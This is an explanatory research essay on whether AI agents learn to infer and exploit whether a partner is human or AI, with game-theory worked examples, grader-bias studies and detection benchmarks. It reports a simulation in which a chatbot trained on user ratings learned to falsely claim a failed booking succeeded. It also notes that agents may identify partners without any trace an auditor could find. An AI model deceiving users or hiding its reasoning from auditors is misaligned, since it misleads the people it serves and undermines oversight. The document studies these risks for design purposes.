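With *w* = 0, only the agent's own payoff counts. The best blind policy is to defect on everyone, which earns 32 points. An agent that knows the type defects on humans for 50 points and cooperates with AIs for 30, an average of 40. Knowing the type is therefore worth 8 points. Hiding the type doesn't help the humans here, who get no points either way, and the AIs lose the agent's cooperation.

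With *w* = 0.5, the best blind policy is to cooperate with everyone, which earns 45 points. The informed agent earns 50 by defecting on humans and 45 by cooperating with AIs, an average of 47.5, so knowing the type adds only 2.5 points. Above *w* = 2/3, cooperation earns more than defection with both types, so knowing the type adds nothing.

A very small weight makes the problem slightly worse, raising the value of information from 8 to about 8.8 at *w* = 0.08. Concern for the partner adds to the informed agent's return from cooperating with AIs, while the blind agent still defects against everyone. Above that weight, the blind agent does better by cooperating, and the value of information falls by 1.5 points for every 0.1 added to *w*.

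These figures assume that the agent can identify the type perfectly. With *w* = 0, a cue that is 80% accurate for both types would be worth 4.4 points. With *w* = 0.5, the same cue would be worth nothing, because the agent must be at least 84% sure that a partner is human before defecting raises its expected reward. A moderate weight can therefore be enough if the designer also removes the strongest cues.

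Inequity aversion removes the incentive to learn the type once β is above 0.4. It also lets the agent keep defecting against defectors, which a partner-weighted agent with *w* above 2/3 has no reason to do in a single round. But the values of α and β have to suit the task. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In this example, those values would make knowing the type worth 8.1 points, slightly more than with no inequity aversion.

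The example makes several assumptions:

- **Type determines behaviour.** If the humans retaliated exactly as the AIs do, the same policy would be best with both, and knowing the type would be worth nothing at any *w*.
- **The two types are equally common.** If nine partners in ten were AIs, the best blind policy at *w* = 0 would be to cooperate, and knowing the type would be worth 2 points instead of 8.
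- **The agent has only two policies.** This matters less than it might seem. If each round led to another with probability 0.9, the values of 8 and 2.5 would hold even if the agent could use any policy, because one defection permanently ends an AI's cooperation.
- **The AIs never forgive.** If they played tit-for-tat, a blind agent could use the earlier policy of testing each partner with one defection. With *w* = 0 and a 0.9 chance of another round, that policy earns about 38.8 points on average here, leaving at most 1.3 points to gain from knowing the type in advance.

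A low value of information therefore does not prove that an agent treats humans and AIs equally, because an agent that tests its partners still ends up exploiting the humans. How quickly it could do this in practice depends on how differently humans and AIs play.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the incentive to learn an attribute from the incentive to respond to it. In one of their examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from the high school they attended. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade. Adding race to the model's inputs would not improve its predictions, but they still vary with race through the school. Tit-for-tat also responds to partner type indirectly when it retaliates against people who defect by mistake.

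A designer can estimate the incentive before training. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that the developer of a machine learning system knows the system's objective and what information it receives, whereas these are often unknown for human decision-makers. Predicting how partners will respond is harder, and when the partners are people, it probably requires data from real interactions.

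### Ratings that only people give

The reward can also reveal partner type through its input data. Developers can train on ratings that chat services collect from their users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for example, describes training on "Love Reactions", heart emojis that users can attach to responses. An AI partner in a negotiation would not normally leave one, so if a developer adds a bonus for hearts to the payoff, the reward depends on partner type even if partner type never appears in the code.

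The effect on the agent's behaviour depends on what earns the bonus. A fixed bonus for every human partner violates the anonymity condition, but it gives the agent no reason to treat people differently once an encounter has begun. It would matter if the agent could choose its partners. A bonus that people give only when the agent cooperates could even protect them. In the ten-round example with *w* = 0, a bonus of 25 points would raise the return from cooperating with a human to 55, compared with 50 for defecting. The agent would then do best by cooperating with both humans and AIs, even though its reward would depend on partner type.

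But people sometimes give low ratings to an agent that treats them well. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned it. In training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. An agent trained partly on human ratings could learn to deceive people in ways that would earn it no reward with an AI partner.

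The safest option is to leave such ratings out of the reward when the agent trains with both human and AI partners. If the developer needs a measure of satisfaction, it should come from the same source for both, such as a check of whether the partner got what it asked for. Filling in an average rating for every AI partner would not solve the problem, because the agent's actions would affect the rating only when its partner was human.

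### Graders that see or guess the type

When no formula can score an interaction, developers often use a language model as a grader or train a reward model to predict people's judgements. Either can make the reward depend on partner type if its input includes a label identifying the partner as human or AI.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, which was neutral, contained a person's name, or attributed the document to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Across 10,944 ratings, GPT-6.1 Sol rated the documents with an AI's name 0.09 points lower on average than those with a neutral filename or Popov's first name. Gemini 4 Argon rated them 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated them 0.12 higher.

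The bias varied between documents, and on some it was larger than the averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 added 0.23 points to an extract from a book when it carried an AI's name, but took 0.15 off a teaching assignment. This variation could matter more in training than a constant bias. Some training methods, including the one Piche and colleagues used, compare several attempts at the same situation and reinforce those that score above the average. If a grader took 0.2 points off every interaction with an AI partner, the ranking of the attempts with that partner would not change, but a bias that depends on the text can change which attempt scores highest.

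Popov's graders judged writing rather than how well an agent had treated its partner, so the effect may differ in size for cooperation. The experiment still shows that a designer cannot assume a grader will ignore a label irrelevant to quality.

Removing the label from the grader's input may not be enough, because writing style can reveal whether the partner is human or AI. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language models reviewing research papers preferred papers written by language models, which had shorter sentences and a more varied vocabulary. When a model rephrased human-written papers while preserving their content, their style became more like that of the AI-written papers and their scores rose. A grader with this preference might score an agent's conversation with an AI more highly just because it prefers the AI's writing style.

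Other evidence is less worrying. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that a model did not strongly prefer AI-assisted versions of documents to the human-written originals, although the paper tested only one combination of rewriter and judge. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed an earlier experiment on AI systems' preference for AI-written text and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. It attributes the preference for AI-written text to a taste that models share. If so, choosing a grader from a different company would not remove the bias.

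Where possible, the developer should calculate the reward directly from moves and payoffs. If a task needs a grader, the developer can give the grader a summary of the offers, agreements and outcomes instead of the partner's own words. To check for bias, the developer can have the grader score the same interactions twice with only the partner's label changed, then do the same with the partner's messages rewritten in the other type's style. The comparison should cover individual interactions as well as averages, since in Popov's experiment opposite biases on different documents partly cancelled out.

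## Withholding partner labels from what the agent observes

Even if the reward doesn't depend on whether a partner is human or AI, the agent may still find this information in its input. In a simulated game, the partner's type might be a single number that the designer can delete. But an agent built on a language model may read email, look up customer records and keep notes, and any of these can reveal the partner's type.

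### Where labels enter the input

| Channel | How it can carry a type label | How a designer can close it |
|---|---|---|
| State flag | A field in the simulator's output is 1 for people and 0 for AIs | Delete the field for every partner |
| Agent index | People have the numbers 0 to 15 and AIs 16 to 31 | Draw a new random number for each encounter |
| Name | The partner appears as "Maria" or as "purchasing-agent-7" | Give every partner a pseudonym from the same pool |
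| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions mention "another AI agent" | Write "the other party" for everyone |
| Message metadata | A sender field shows a mail program or an automated client | Pass on only the text of the message |
| Tools and account records | A customer file contains a date of birth, or a key that software uses to log in | Return only the fields the task needs |
| Memory | The agent's notes from an earlier encounter call the partner a bot | Clear the notes, or strip statements of type from them |
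| Credentials | A certificate proves that the partner is a person, or registers it as an agent | Have separate software check the certificate and report only that it is valid |

Carelessly deleting identifying information can itself reveal which partners are human. If a designer blanks out the dates of birth in people's records, and AIs' records never had that field, the blank identifies people. The input format can also reveal a partner's type. If a language-model agent receives people's messages as user turns and other agents' messages as tool output, it can tell them apart whatever the messages contain, so both have to arrive in the same format.

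A designer can check for leftover labels by replaying an encounter with the partner's type switched in the simulator but its moves and messages unchanged. If the agent's input differs at all, a label remains. This check does not detect cues in the partner's moves, wording or timing, because the replay holds them fixed.

Partner labels are hardest to withhold from an agent's memory, because an agent that reciprocates needs to know how each partner behaved in earlier encounters. Clearing its notes removes that record along with the label. A designer can keep the record by giving each partner a lasting pseudonym that doesn't reveal its type, but the agent can still learn to treat each partner individually, which has its own risks.

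Some of these labels return once the agent is in use. Designers can leave out state flags and indices, but a business that deploys the agent may write its own system prompt, accounts have real names, and partners introduce themselves. Credentials may also become more common. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe digital identity wallets that could hold proof of an AI agent's identity and of what it is authorized to do.

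An agent that never saw a type label in training has not learned to ignore one. If a partner then announces that it is an AI, the agent's response depends on behavior it learned elsewhere. It is safer to run the same filter in deployment as in training.

### An experiment that withheld players' identities

No experiment described here withholds a human-or-AI label while keeping everything else the same. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) ran a close substitute in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, withholding individual identity from AI agents that played only each other.

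Son and colleagues trained 32 agents to play the prisoner's dilemma by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the long-run return from each action. In every round, each agent used a second network to choose a partner from the other 31. Both networks received the last 1, 5 or 10 moves of the agent in question. In half of the six settings, they also received its index as a five-digit binary code, so that agent 13 appeared as 01101. The researchers ran each setting 20 times, for 200,000 rounds a run, and measured how often both players cooperated in the last 100 rounds.

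With the index and a one-move history, mutual cooperation averaged less than 30% of interactions, significantly below the level without the index. It had risen to about 40% early in training before falling back. With the index and histories of 5 or 10 moves, it averaged more than 50%, and the confidence intervals overlapped with those of the runs without the index. The index therefore no longer had a detectable effect, although 20 runs might be too few to detect a small one.

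When an agent sees only its partner's last move, it can't distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a retaliator that has just cooperated. If it defects against partners that look cooperative, they often retaliate, so it learns to cooperate. An agent that also sees an index identifying each partner can learn which ones are safe to exploit.

Son and colleagues also think the index makes learning harder for cooperators than for defectors. Few agents choose a known defector as a partner, so a defector mostly plays the partner it has chosen and only has to learn to defect against that one. A cooperator attracts several defectors and has to learn to retaliate against each index separately. With longer histories, agents rely more on what a partner has done and can use one learned response with many partners.

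Longer histories also helped defectors for a time. Without the index, agents that saw one move reached a high level of cooperation within about 50,000 rounds, while those that saw 5 or 10 took about 100,000. Retaliators defect more often than unconditional cooperators, so defectors could use the longer records to avoid them.

It's unclear whether a human-or-AI label would have the same effect, because Son and colleagues leave group labels to future work. A cooperator could learn to retaliate against a whole type at once, so it might have less to learn than with 31 separate indices. But a defector could learn to exploit a whole type just as quickly. The agents also chose their partners, which many deployed agents cannot do, and the experiment measured cooperation across the whole population, not whether agents treated different groups equally. The result is a reason for designers who have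 to keep a lasting identifier to supply a longer record of conduct with it.

In the earlier design that inspired the experiment, the network that chose partners had implicit information about their identities. To avoid this, Son and colleagues apply the same network to each candidate's record separately, so the network receives a candidate's identity only if the researchers include it.

### Deleting an attribute and recovering it

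Algorithmic fairness researchers have tested more directly whether removing a label also removes the information it carries. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) removed gender or race from three standard datasets and trained classifiers to predict it from the remaining features. They also made a stricter version of the Adult dataset, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. For this version, they removed gender, age, marital status, race and every feature whose correlation with any of these exceeded 0.35.

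| Dataset | Deleted attribute | Accuracy from always guessing the larger group | Best accuracy in recovering it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender | 68% | 86% | 0.94 |
| Adult, without strong correlates | Gender | 68% | 75% | 0.79–0.80 |
| Crime | Race | 58% | 95% | 0.99 |
| German | Gender | 69% | 73% | 0.51–0.71 |

AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen member of one group as more likely to belong to that group than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recovery gives 1. The ranges cover three kinds of classifier.

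In the stricter version of Adult, six features remained: education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. A clerical job made the classifier more likely to label a person a woman, and longer hours made it more likely to label them a man. Neither feature is conclusive on its own, but the classifier could still separate men from women fairly well using all six.

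In *redundant encoding*, the remaining features jointly contain the information in a deleted one. Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, give examples from a system that reads CVs. Hobbies can hint at gender, as can the grammatical endings of words in some languages. The age at which someone started university can also hint at gender where only men do military service. They accept that deletion can work for conventional programs with little data, but think it is hopeless to find and correct every such link by hand when a system uses hundreds or thousands of attributes.

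Removing the features most correlated with partner type is not enough, because features can be informative only in combination. Suppose half of people write short, casual messages and half write long, formal ones, while half of AIs write short, formal messages and half write long, casual ones. Half of each group writes short messages and half of each group writes casually, so an agent can't infer partner type from length or tone alone. But it can identify every partner from the two together. A designer who screened each feature separately would find no correlation and keep both.

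Deleting features also reduced the best model's accuracy at predicting income, from 87.0% with the full Adult features to 83.8% with the stricter set. About 75% of people in the data earn less than $50,000, so a model that always predicted the lower income would be right for all of them. The stricter set therefore removed about a quarter of the best model's advantage over that simple rule. An agent may face a similar trade-off, because the messages that reveal a partner's type also contain the partner's offers and reasons.

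Cornacchia and colleagues then looked for signs of gender in the income models' decisions. For each person a model placed in the lower income group, they generated 100 altered profiles that the same model would place in the higher group. They had the gender classifier label these profiles. Women's profiles changed to "male" far more often than men's changed to "female". For the most accurate model, the difference was 70 percentage points with the full feature set and 69 with the stricter one. Removing the correlates reduced the difference from 67 to 40 points for logistic regression but increased it from 71 to 92 for a neural network.

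These figures don't prove that the models inferred gender. If men in the data work longer hours and longer hours predict higher pay, then raising the hours in a woman's profile raises her predicted pay and also makes the profile look more like a man's. The same ambiguity arises with an agent that responds to defections, if people defect more often than AIs.

Cornacchia and colleagues also gave their classifiers the correct gender of every person in the training data, whereas an agent in identity-blind training never receives its partner's correct type. The agent will therefore learn to infer type only as far as doing so raises its reward. The recovery rates measure how much information remains after deletion, but they don't show how much of it an agent would use.

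How well a withheld label can be recovered also depends on what other information remains. In the German credit data, sex was predicted poorly. The 73% accuracy, on a test set of 100 people, is only four more correct answers than always guessing "male". An agent that sees only a few moves in a game may have similarly little to go on, while one that reads whole conversations is probably closer to the Crime data, where 98 features remained.

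Ruf and Detyniecki recommend keeping the protected attribute, under restricted access, to check whether outcomes are fair. A designer can do the same with partner type by recording it in a log that auditors can read but the agent cannot. Without such a log, nobody could calculate how often the agent cooperates with people and with AIs.

### What the human partner knows

Hiding a partner's type from the agent is different from hiding the agent's type from its partner. An agent can be unaware that its partner is human while the partner knows that the agent is an AI. A designer could also hide each side's type from the other, which may seem fairer and can produce more cooperation.

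Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, tested how knowing whether a partner is a human or a bot affects cooperation. In their study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, about half with another person and the rest with a bot. The bot used S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. In each group, the researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a human or a bot, and told the others the opposite.

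People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. The bots did better mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game, while the bots kept it steady. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, whether or not it was one. This difference was not significant in the first round, but it was in the second and third, even after controlling for how the partner had played. Disclosing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage.

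Neither experience nor advice removed the prejudice. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but these participants behaved much like those who were not told this. The experiment is several years old and used a game without conversation, so the size of the effect may differ for people who now talk to AI systems every day.

### What the EU requires people to be told

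Most agents on the EU market can no longer legally leave people unaware that they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins, according to the European Commission's *Article 50* page. Exceptions cover cases where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, and some systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

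Under the non-binding guidelines, an agent that makes bookings, negotiates contracts or handles correspondence should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will meet people, the agent should disclose both facts wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. It must also do so whenever someone asks. The duty does not cover exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person.

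A designer can still hide partner type from the agent, because Article 50 governs only what people learn about the AI. An agent can comply if it is told only that it is an AI and whom it represents. It can open every conversation with the same disclosure, whether the reader is a person or another agent. The disclosure may be unnecessary when the reader is a machine, but it does no harm.

According to the European Commission, the Act does not apply to testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A laboratory could therefore train an agent without telling either side whether its partner is human or AI, and then have to tell people that the agent is an AI once it is in use.

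Other companies' agents will announce that they are AIs, which puts the partner label back into the messages that a supposedly blind agent reads. If only AIs make such announcements, the agent can infer that a partner who makes none is human. The designer can filter the announcements out of the agent's copy of the conversation and leave them in place for any person following it. The filter should also remove people's statements that they are human.

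The other difficulty is that people who know they are dealing with an AI may behave differently. S++, the algorithm used by the bots in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study, adjusted to this. It keeps an "aspiration level", its expected payoff per round. The level starts at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. When partners defect, the level falls, and S++ becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The level fell when bots played people, and fell further when those people knew they were playing a bot. It stayed much higher in simulated games between bots.

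If people defect more when told that their partner is an AI, an agent that reciprocates will cooperate with them less, even with every type label removed. Conduct-conditional parity allows the resulting gap between human and AI partners. To predict the size of this gap, a designer should train and test the agent with people who know that it is an AI, or with user simulators based on such people. Data from people who thought they were playing another person would probably make human partners look more cooperative than they will be in deployment.

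## How agents infer partner type from behaviour

An agent that isn't told its partner's type can work out whether the partner is human more quickly when humans and AIs play and write more differently. It would need about four rounds in one prisoner's dilemma, but about 30 messages if it relied on a single habit of wording.

### How the evidence adds up

Bayes' rule describes how an observation *o*, such as a cooperative move, should change the odds that a partner is an AI:

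P(AI | o) / P(human | o) = [P(AI) / P(human)] × [P(o | AI) / P(o | human)]

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the observation. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often AIs and humans produce that observation. A trained network only has to behave roughly as if it were doing this calculation.

If the observations are independent once the partner's type is fixed, their likelihood ratios multiply. It is easier to take logarithms and add them. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds:

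log₂(odds after n observations) = log₂(starting odds) + Σ log₂[P(oᵢ | AI) / P(oᵢ | human)]

Even odds correspond to 0 bits. To be 95% sure that a partner is an AI, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1, or about 4.25 bits.

Some observations will point the wrong way, since an AI that usually cooperates still defects now and then. The average evidence per observation from an AI partner is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

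D(AI ‖ human) = Σ P(o | AI) × log₂[P(o | AI) / P(o | human)]

The sum runs over every observation the agent could make. The divergence is zero if humans and AIs produce each observation equally often, and positive otherwise. The agent can therefore identify the partner's type from even a very weak cue if it sees enough independent instances of it. When the partner is human, evidence builds up at a different rate, D(human ‖ AI), which swaps the two types in the formula. Dividing 4.25 by the relevant divergence gives a rough estimate of how many observations the agent needs.

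### Two worked cases

Gao and Raffo (2026) report the rates for the first case in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. They had five small open models play 100 rounds and compared them with people in an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022). When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and Google's Gemma 7B 88%.

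In the second case, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries and a user simulator completed the same retail customer-service tasks by chatting with an AI agent. Politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of the simulator's turns and 19.9% of people's.

| | Cooperative moves | Politeness markers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among AIs | 88% | 39.2% |
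| Rate among humans | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| Evidence when it occurs | 1.63 bits towards AI | 0.98 bits towards AI |
| Evidence when it does not | 2.57 bits towards human | 0.40 bits towards human |
| Average evidence, AI partner | 1.12 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Average evidence, human partner | 1.38 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Observations to reach 95%, AI partner | 3.8 | 30 |
| Observations to reach 95%, human partner | 3.1 | 34 |

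A cooperative move is 0.88 / 0.285 = 3.09 times as likely from Gemma as from a person, so it gives log₂ 3.09 = 1.63 bits of evidence for Gemma. A defection is 0.715 / 0.12 = 5.96 times as likely from a person, which gives 2.57 bits of evidence for a person. When the partner is Gemma, the evidence for Gemma averages 0.88 × 1.63 − 0.12 × 2.57 = 1.12 bits a round.

Some moves change the agent's belief about its partner more than others. The agent becomes 97% sure that it is playing Gemma after three cooperative moves in a row, or that it is playing a person after two defections in a row. If it stopped as soon as it was 95% sure either way, it would take an average of 4.2 rounds with Gemma and 3.6 with a person.

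Politeness is a much weaker cue, and few retail chats are likely to last 30 turns. But a message contains many other cues. Seshadri and colleagues also found questions in 18.8% of the simulator's turns and 9.8% of people's. If questions were independent of politeness, an agent that used both would need about 22 turns to identify a simulator. Because polite requests are often questions, the two cues overlap, and the agent would need more turns than that.

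Less than 95% certainty is sometimes enough for an agent. In the earlier ten-round example, an agent that gave its partner's payoff half weight gained by defecting once it was 84% sure that the partner was human. It would reach 84% in about 19 turns from politeness markers alone.

The starting odds also matter. If nine in ten partners are AIs and the agent starts with that expectation, a single cooperative move is enough to make it 95% sure that its partner is an AI. Identifying a person would then take five or six rounds instead of three.

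### When the assumptions fail

Both cases assume that a partner's actions are independent from one round or turn to the next, but real people are more consistent. In the extreme case, 28.5% of people would always cooperate and the rest would always defect. After four cooperative moves, an agent that assumed independence would be 99% sure that its partner was Gemma, when it should be 68% sure. After ten such moves, the evidence would slightly favour a person, because Gemma would probably have defected by then.

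Bayes' rule still works when observations aren't independent, as long as each likelihood ratio is conditioned on the history so far. The agent's own moves are part of that history, so it can probe its partner with moves, such as an unprovoked defection, that will draw different responses from humans and AIs.

The other assumption, that the agent knows both rates, is harder to meet. Gao and Raffo's figures come from separate games in which people played other people, while Gemma played a memoryless AI agent. If people and Gemma faced the same agent, the rates might differ, particularly if the people knew their partner was an AI.

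Cooperation rates also vary with the model and the setting. Microsoft's Phi cooperated in 50% of rounds when partners changed, so it would take about 29 rounds to identify instead of four. When partners stayed the same, Phi cooperated in 28% of rounds and people in 56.1%. Based on Phi's rates, a defection therefore suggests a human partner when partners change and an AI partner when they stay the same. Alibaba's Qwen cooperated in every round in both settings, so one defection would rule it out.

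Larger models vary just as much. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average in one-shot games, according to the meta-analysis Affonso cites.

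If half of an agent's AI partners cooperated at GPT-5 Nano's rate and half at Claude Opus 4.6's, together they would cooperate 36.5% of the time. People cooperate almost exactly as often, so a single move gives the agent almost no information about whether its partner is human or AI. A run of moves is more informative, because about 46% of these AIs would defect five times in a row, compared with 10% of people if people defected independently from move to move.

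Affonso also found that cooperation rates changed sharply between model generations. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An agent that learned to treat defection as a sign of a human partner could therefore be wrong about most of its partners a year later.

The timing of a partner's defections can be more distinctive than their overall rate. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, whereas people typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games. However, an agent can use what it learns from the last round only if it meets the same partner again.

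### Programs that recognised one another

Designers can also make programs recognisable to each other. In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered about 60 programs in a prisoner's dilemma tournament modelled on Axelrod's. Each program began with a prearranged sequence of five to ten moves. If its opponent played the matching sequence, the program treated it as a teammate. One of the two then cooperated in every round while the other defected, which gave the defector the highest possible payoff. The Southampton programs defected against outsiders to keep rivals' scores down. The team took the top three places, while many of the programs that had cooperated with defecting teammates finished near the bottom.

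An opponent moving at random would match a given five-move sequence in one game out of 32, and a ten-move sequence in one out of 1,024. Matching the sequence therefore provides 5 to 10 bits of evidence that the opponent isn't moving at random. Even five moves are enough to raise that probability from 50% to 97%.

The Southampton programs recognised their teammates by their moves, so the organisers did not need to tell them who their teammates were, and removing labels would not have prevented this favouritism. However, the team designed the signal in those moves by hand, so its success is not evidence that agents would develop one through ordinary training.

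### When hiding identity creates a reason to infer it

Weis and colleagues showed that agents can learn to identify their partners through training alone, and that hiding partners' identities can cause them to learn this. Their agents were small recurrent networks that played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Each player earned 1 point a round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player that defected on a cooperator earned 2, and the cooperator lost 1.

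Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers gave the agents no identifiers, so an agent could infer what kind of opponent it faced only from the history of play.

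The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. They defected against each other instead when the researchers either revealed the opponent's identity at the start of each game or removed the fixed strategies, so that agents trained only against another learner.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages.

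The agent first trained only against fixed strategies. It learned to work out within a game which strategy it was facing and to switch to the best response. This is *in-context* learning, in which the agent's behaviour changes as the history grows while the network's weights stay the same.

They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best option but gives the extorter the larger share of the gains.

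A simple extortion strategy, built with the method that Press and Dyson published in 2012, shows how this can work with the same payoffs:

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Extorter cooperated, partner defected | 30% |
| Extorter defected, partner cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

A partner that always cooperates with an extorter earns about 0.43 points a round, while the extorter earns 1.29. A partner that always defects cannot be extorted, but it ends up in permanent mutual defection and earns nothing. An agent that adapts to increase its own score will therefore cooperate.

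**Extorting each other.** Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative during a game. Training then reinforced the change, so later games started more cooperatively. The extorters' ability to adapt probably mattered, because two copies of the fixed strategy in the table would eventually both defect in the same round and never cooperate again.

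In the full experiment, the agents learned all of this at once. The fixed strategies gave them a reason to adapt, adapting made them vulnerable to extortion, and extorting each other led them to cooperate.

Knowing an opponent's type was useful because the best response depended on whether that opponent punished defection. When identity was hidden, the agents could find this out only by watching their opponents play. When the researchers revealed the opponent's identity, an agent could choose its response to a fixed strategy from the first round. It could also learn a separate response to other learners, one that did not adapt during the game. Because the learners did not adapt to each other, neither could extort the other, and they settled into mutual defection.

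Hiding partner type could likewise give an agent a reason to infer it, if humans and AIs reward different behaviour. Weis and colleagues' result is partly encouraging because inference led agents to cooperate with other learners. But partway through training, agents that had identified a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat mostly defected against it. A person who rarely retaliates might look much like one of those strategies.

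The experiment is only an analogy for the human–AI case, because its types were strategies and every player was a program. The researchers also revealed far more than a type label would, giving the agent all five probabilities for a fixed strategy. The last stage was unreliable with the more standard of the two algorithms. Pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

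### Language models as judges of human or AI

An agent that converses with its partner has much more evidence of the partner's type than one that sees only moves. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can identify the human from such dialogue. It used 557 pairs of dialogues from an earlier Turing test, in which a human interrogator questioned two witnesses, a person and an AI, for five minutes. For each pair, the model had to pick the dialogue with the human witness, so guessing would be right half the time.

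| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 63.2% |
| Human judges | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9% |

At Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy, the odds that a given verdict is right are about 3.5 to 1, well short of the 19 to 1 in the worked cases. The model was almost as accurate without reasoning, at 77.6%. So an agent might recognise an AI partner without leaving any sign of it in its reasoning for an auditor to find.

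Judges were much less accurate when the AI witness had instructions to act like an introverted, nerdy college student who was into internet culture. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.8% without this persona to 59.0% with it, and GPT-5.5's fell from 93.4% to 57.6%. Human judges fell from 68.5% to 39.9%, which means they usually mistook the AI with the persona for the person.

GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in text, did about equally well with and without personas. But it scored only 59.0% on Eliza, a 1960s keyword-matching chatbot that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both identified every time. An agent that used both kinds of evidence might be harder to fool than either, though Hager and colleagues did not test this.

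Longer dialogues were not consistently easier to judge, even though evidence keeps accumulating in the Bayesian calculation. That calculation assumes that each message is equally informative and that nothing else changes. Hager and colleagues note that the longer dialogues may have involved different AI models and personas, and that there were very few of the longest dialogues.

Several features of the test make it hard to say how an agent would do with its own partners:

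- **The judge saw a human and an AI side by side.** An agent usually has one partner and nothing to compare it with. When GPTZero classified the dialogues one at a time, its accuracy was 77.4%.
- **The interrogators were trying to expose the AI.** Their questions probably produced more revealing answers than an ordinary negotiation would.
- **The best judges were newer than the AIs they judged.** They may have seen text from those models in training, and might do worse with partners from their own generation.
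- **Many AI partners have no reason to pretend to be human.** The results without personas may be a better guide to how easily an agent could recognise them.

Language models have become much better at telling humans from AIs. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on single transcripts, half with human witnesses and half with AIs. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, both worse than guessing. GPT-4 judged the human witnesses to be human only 34.8% of the time, but judged the most convincing AI witness to be human 70.9% of the time.

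Despite these scores, the models may have been able to tell the two groups apart. Reversing all of GPT-4's verdicts would have made 63.6% of them correct. Reinforcement learning could exploit a difference like this because it rewards an agent for responding to each group in ways that earn more reward, even if the agent can't name the groups correctly.

Some models still do poorly at telling humans from AI. *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied an online game in which middle-school students chatted with one another and with AI doubles that imitated them. The researchers later asked GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 27B to classify the players from the transcripts. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct. The models scored between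 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.65 for calling every player human.

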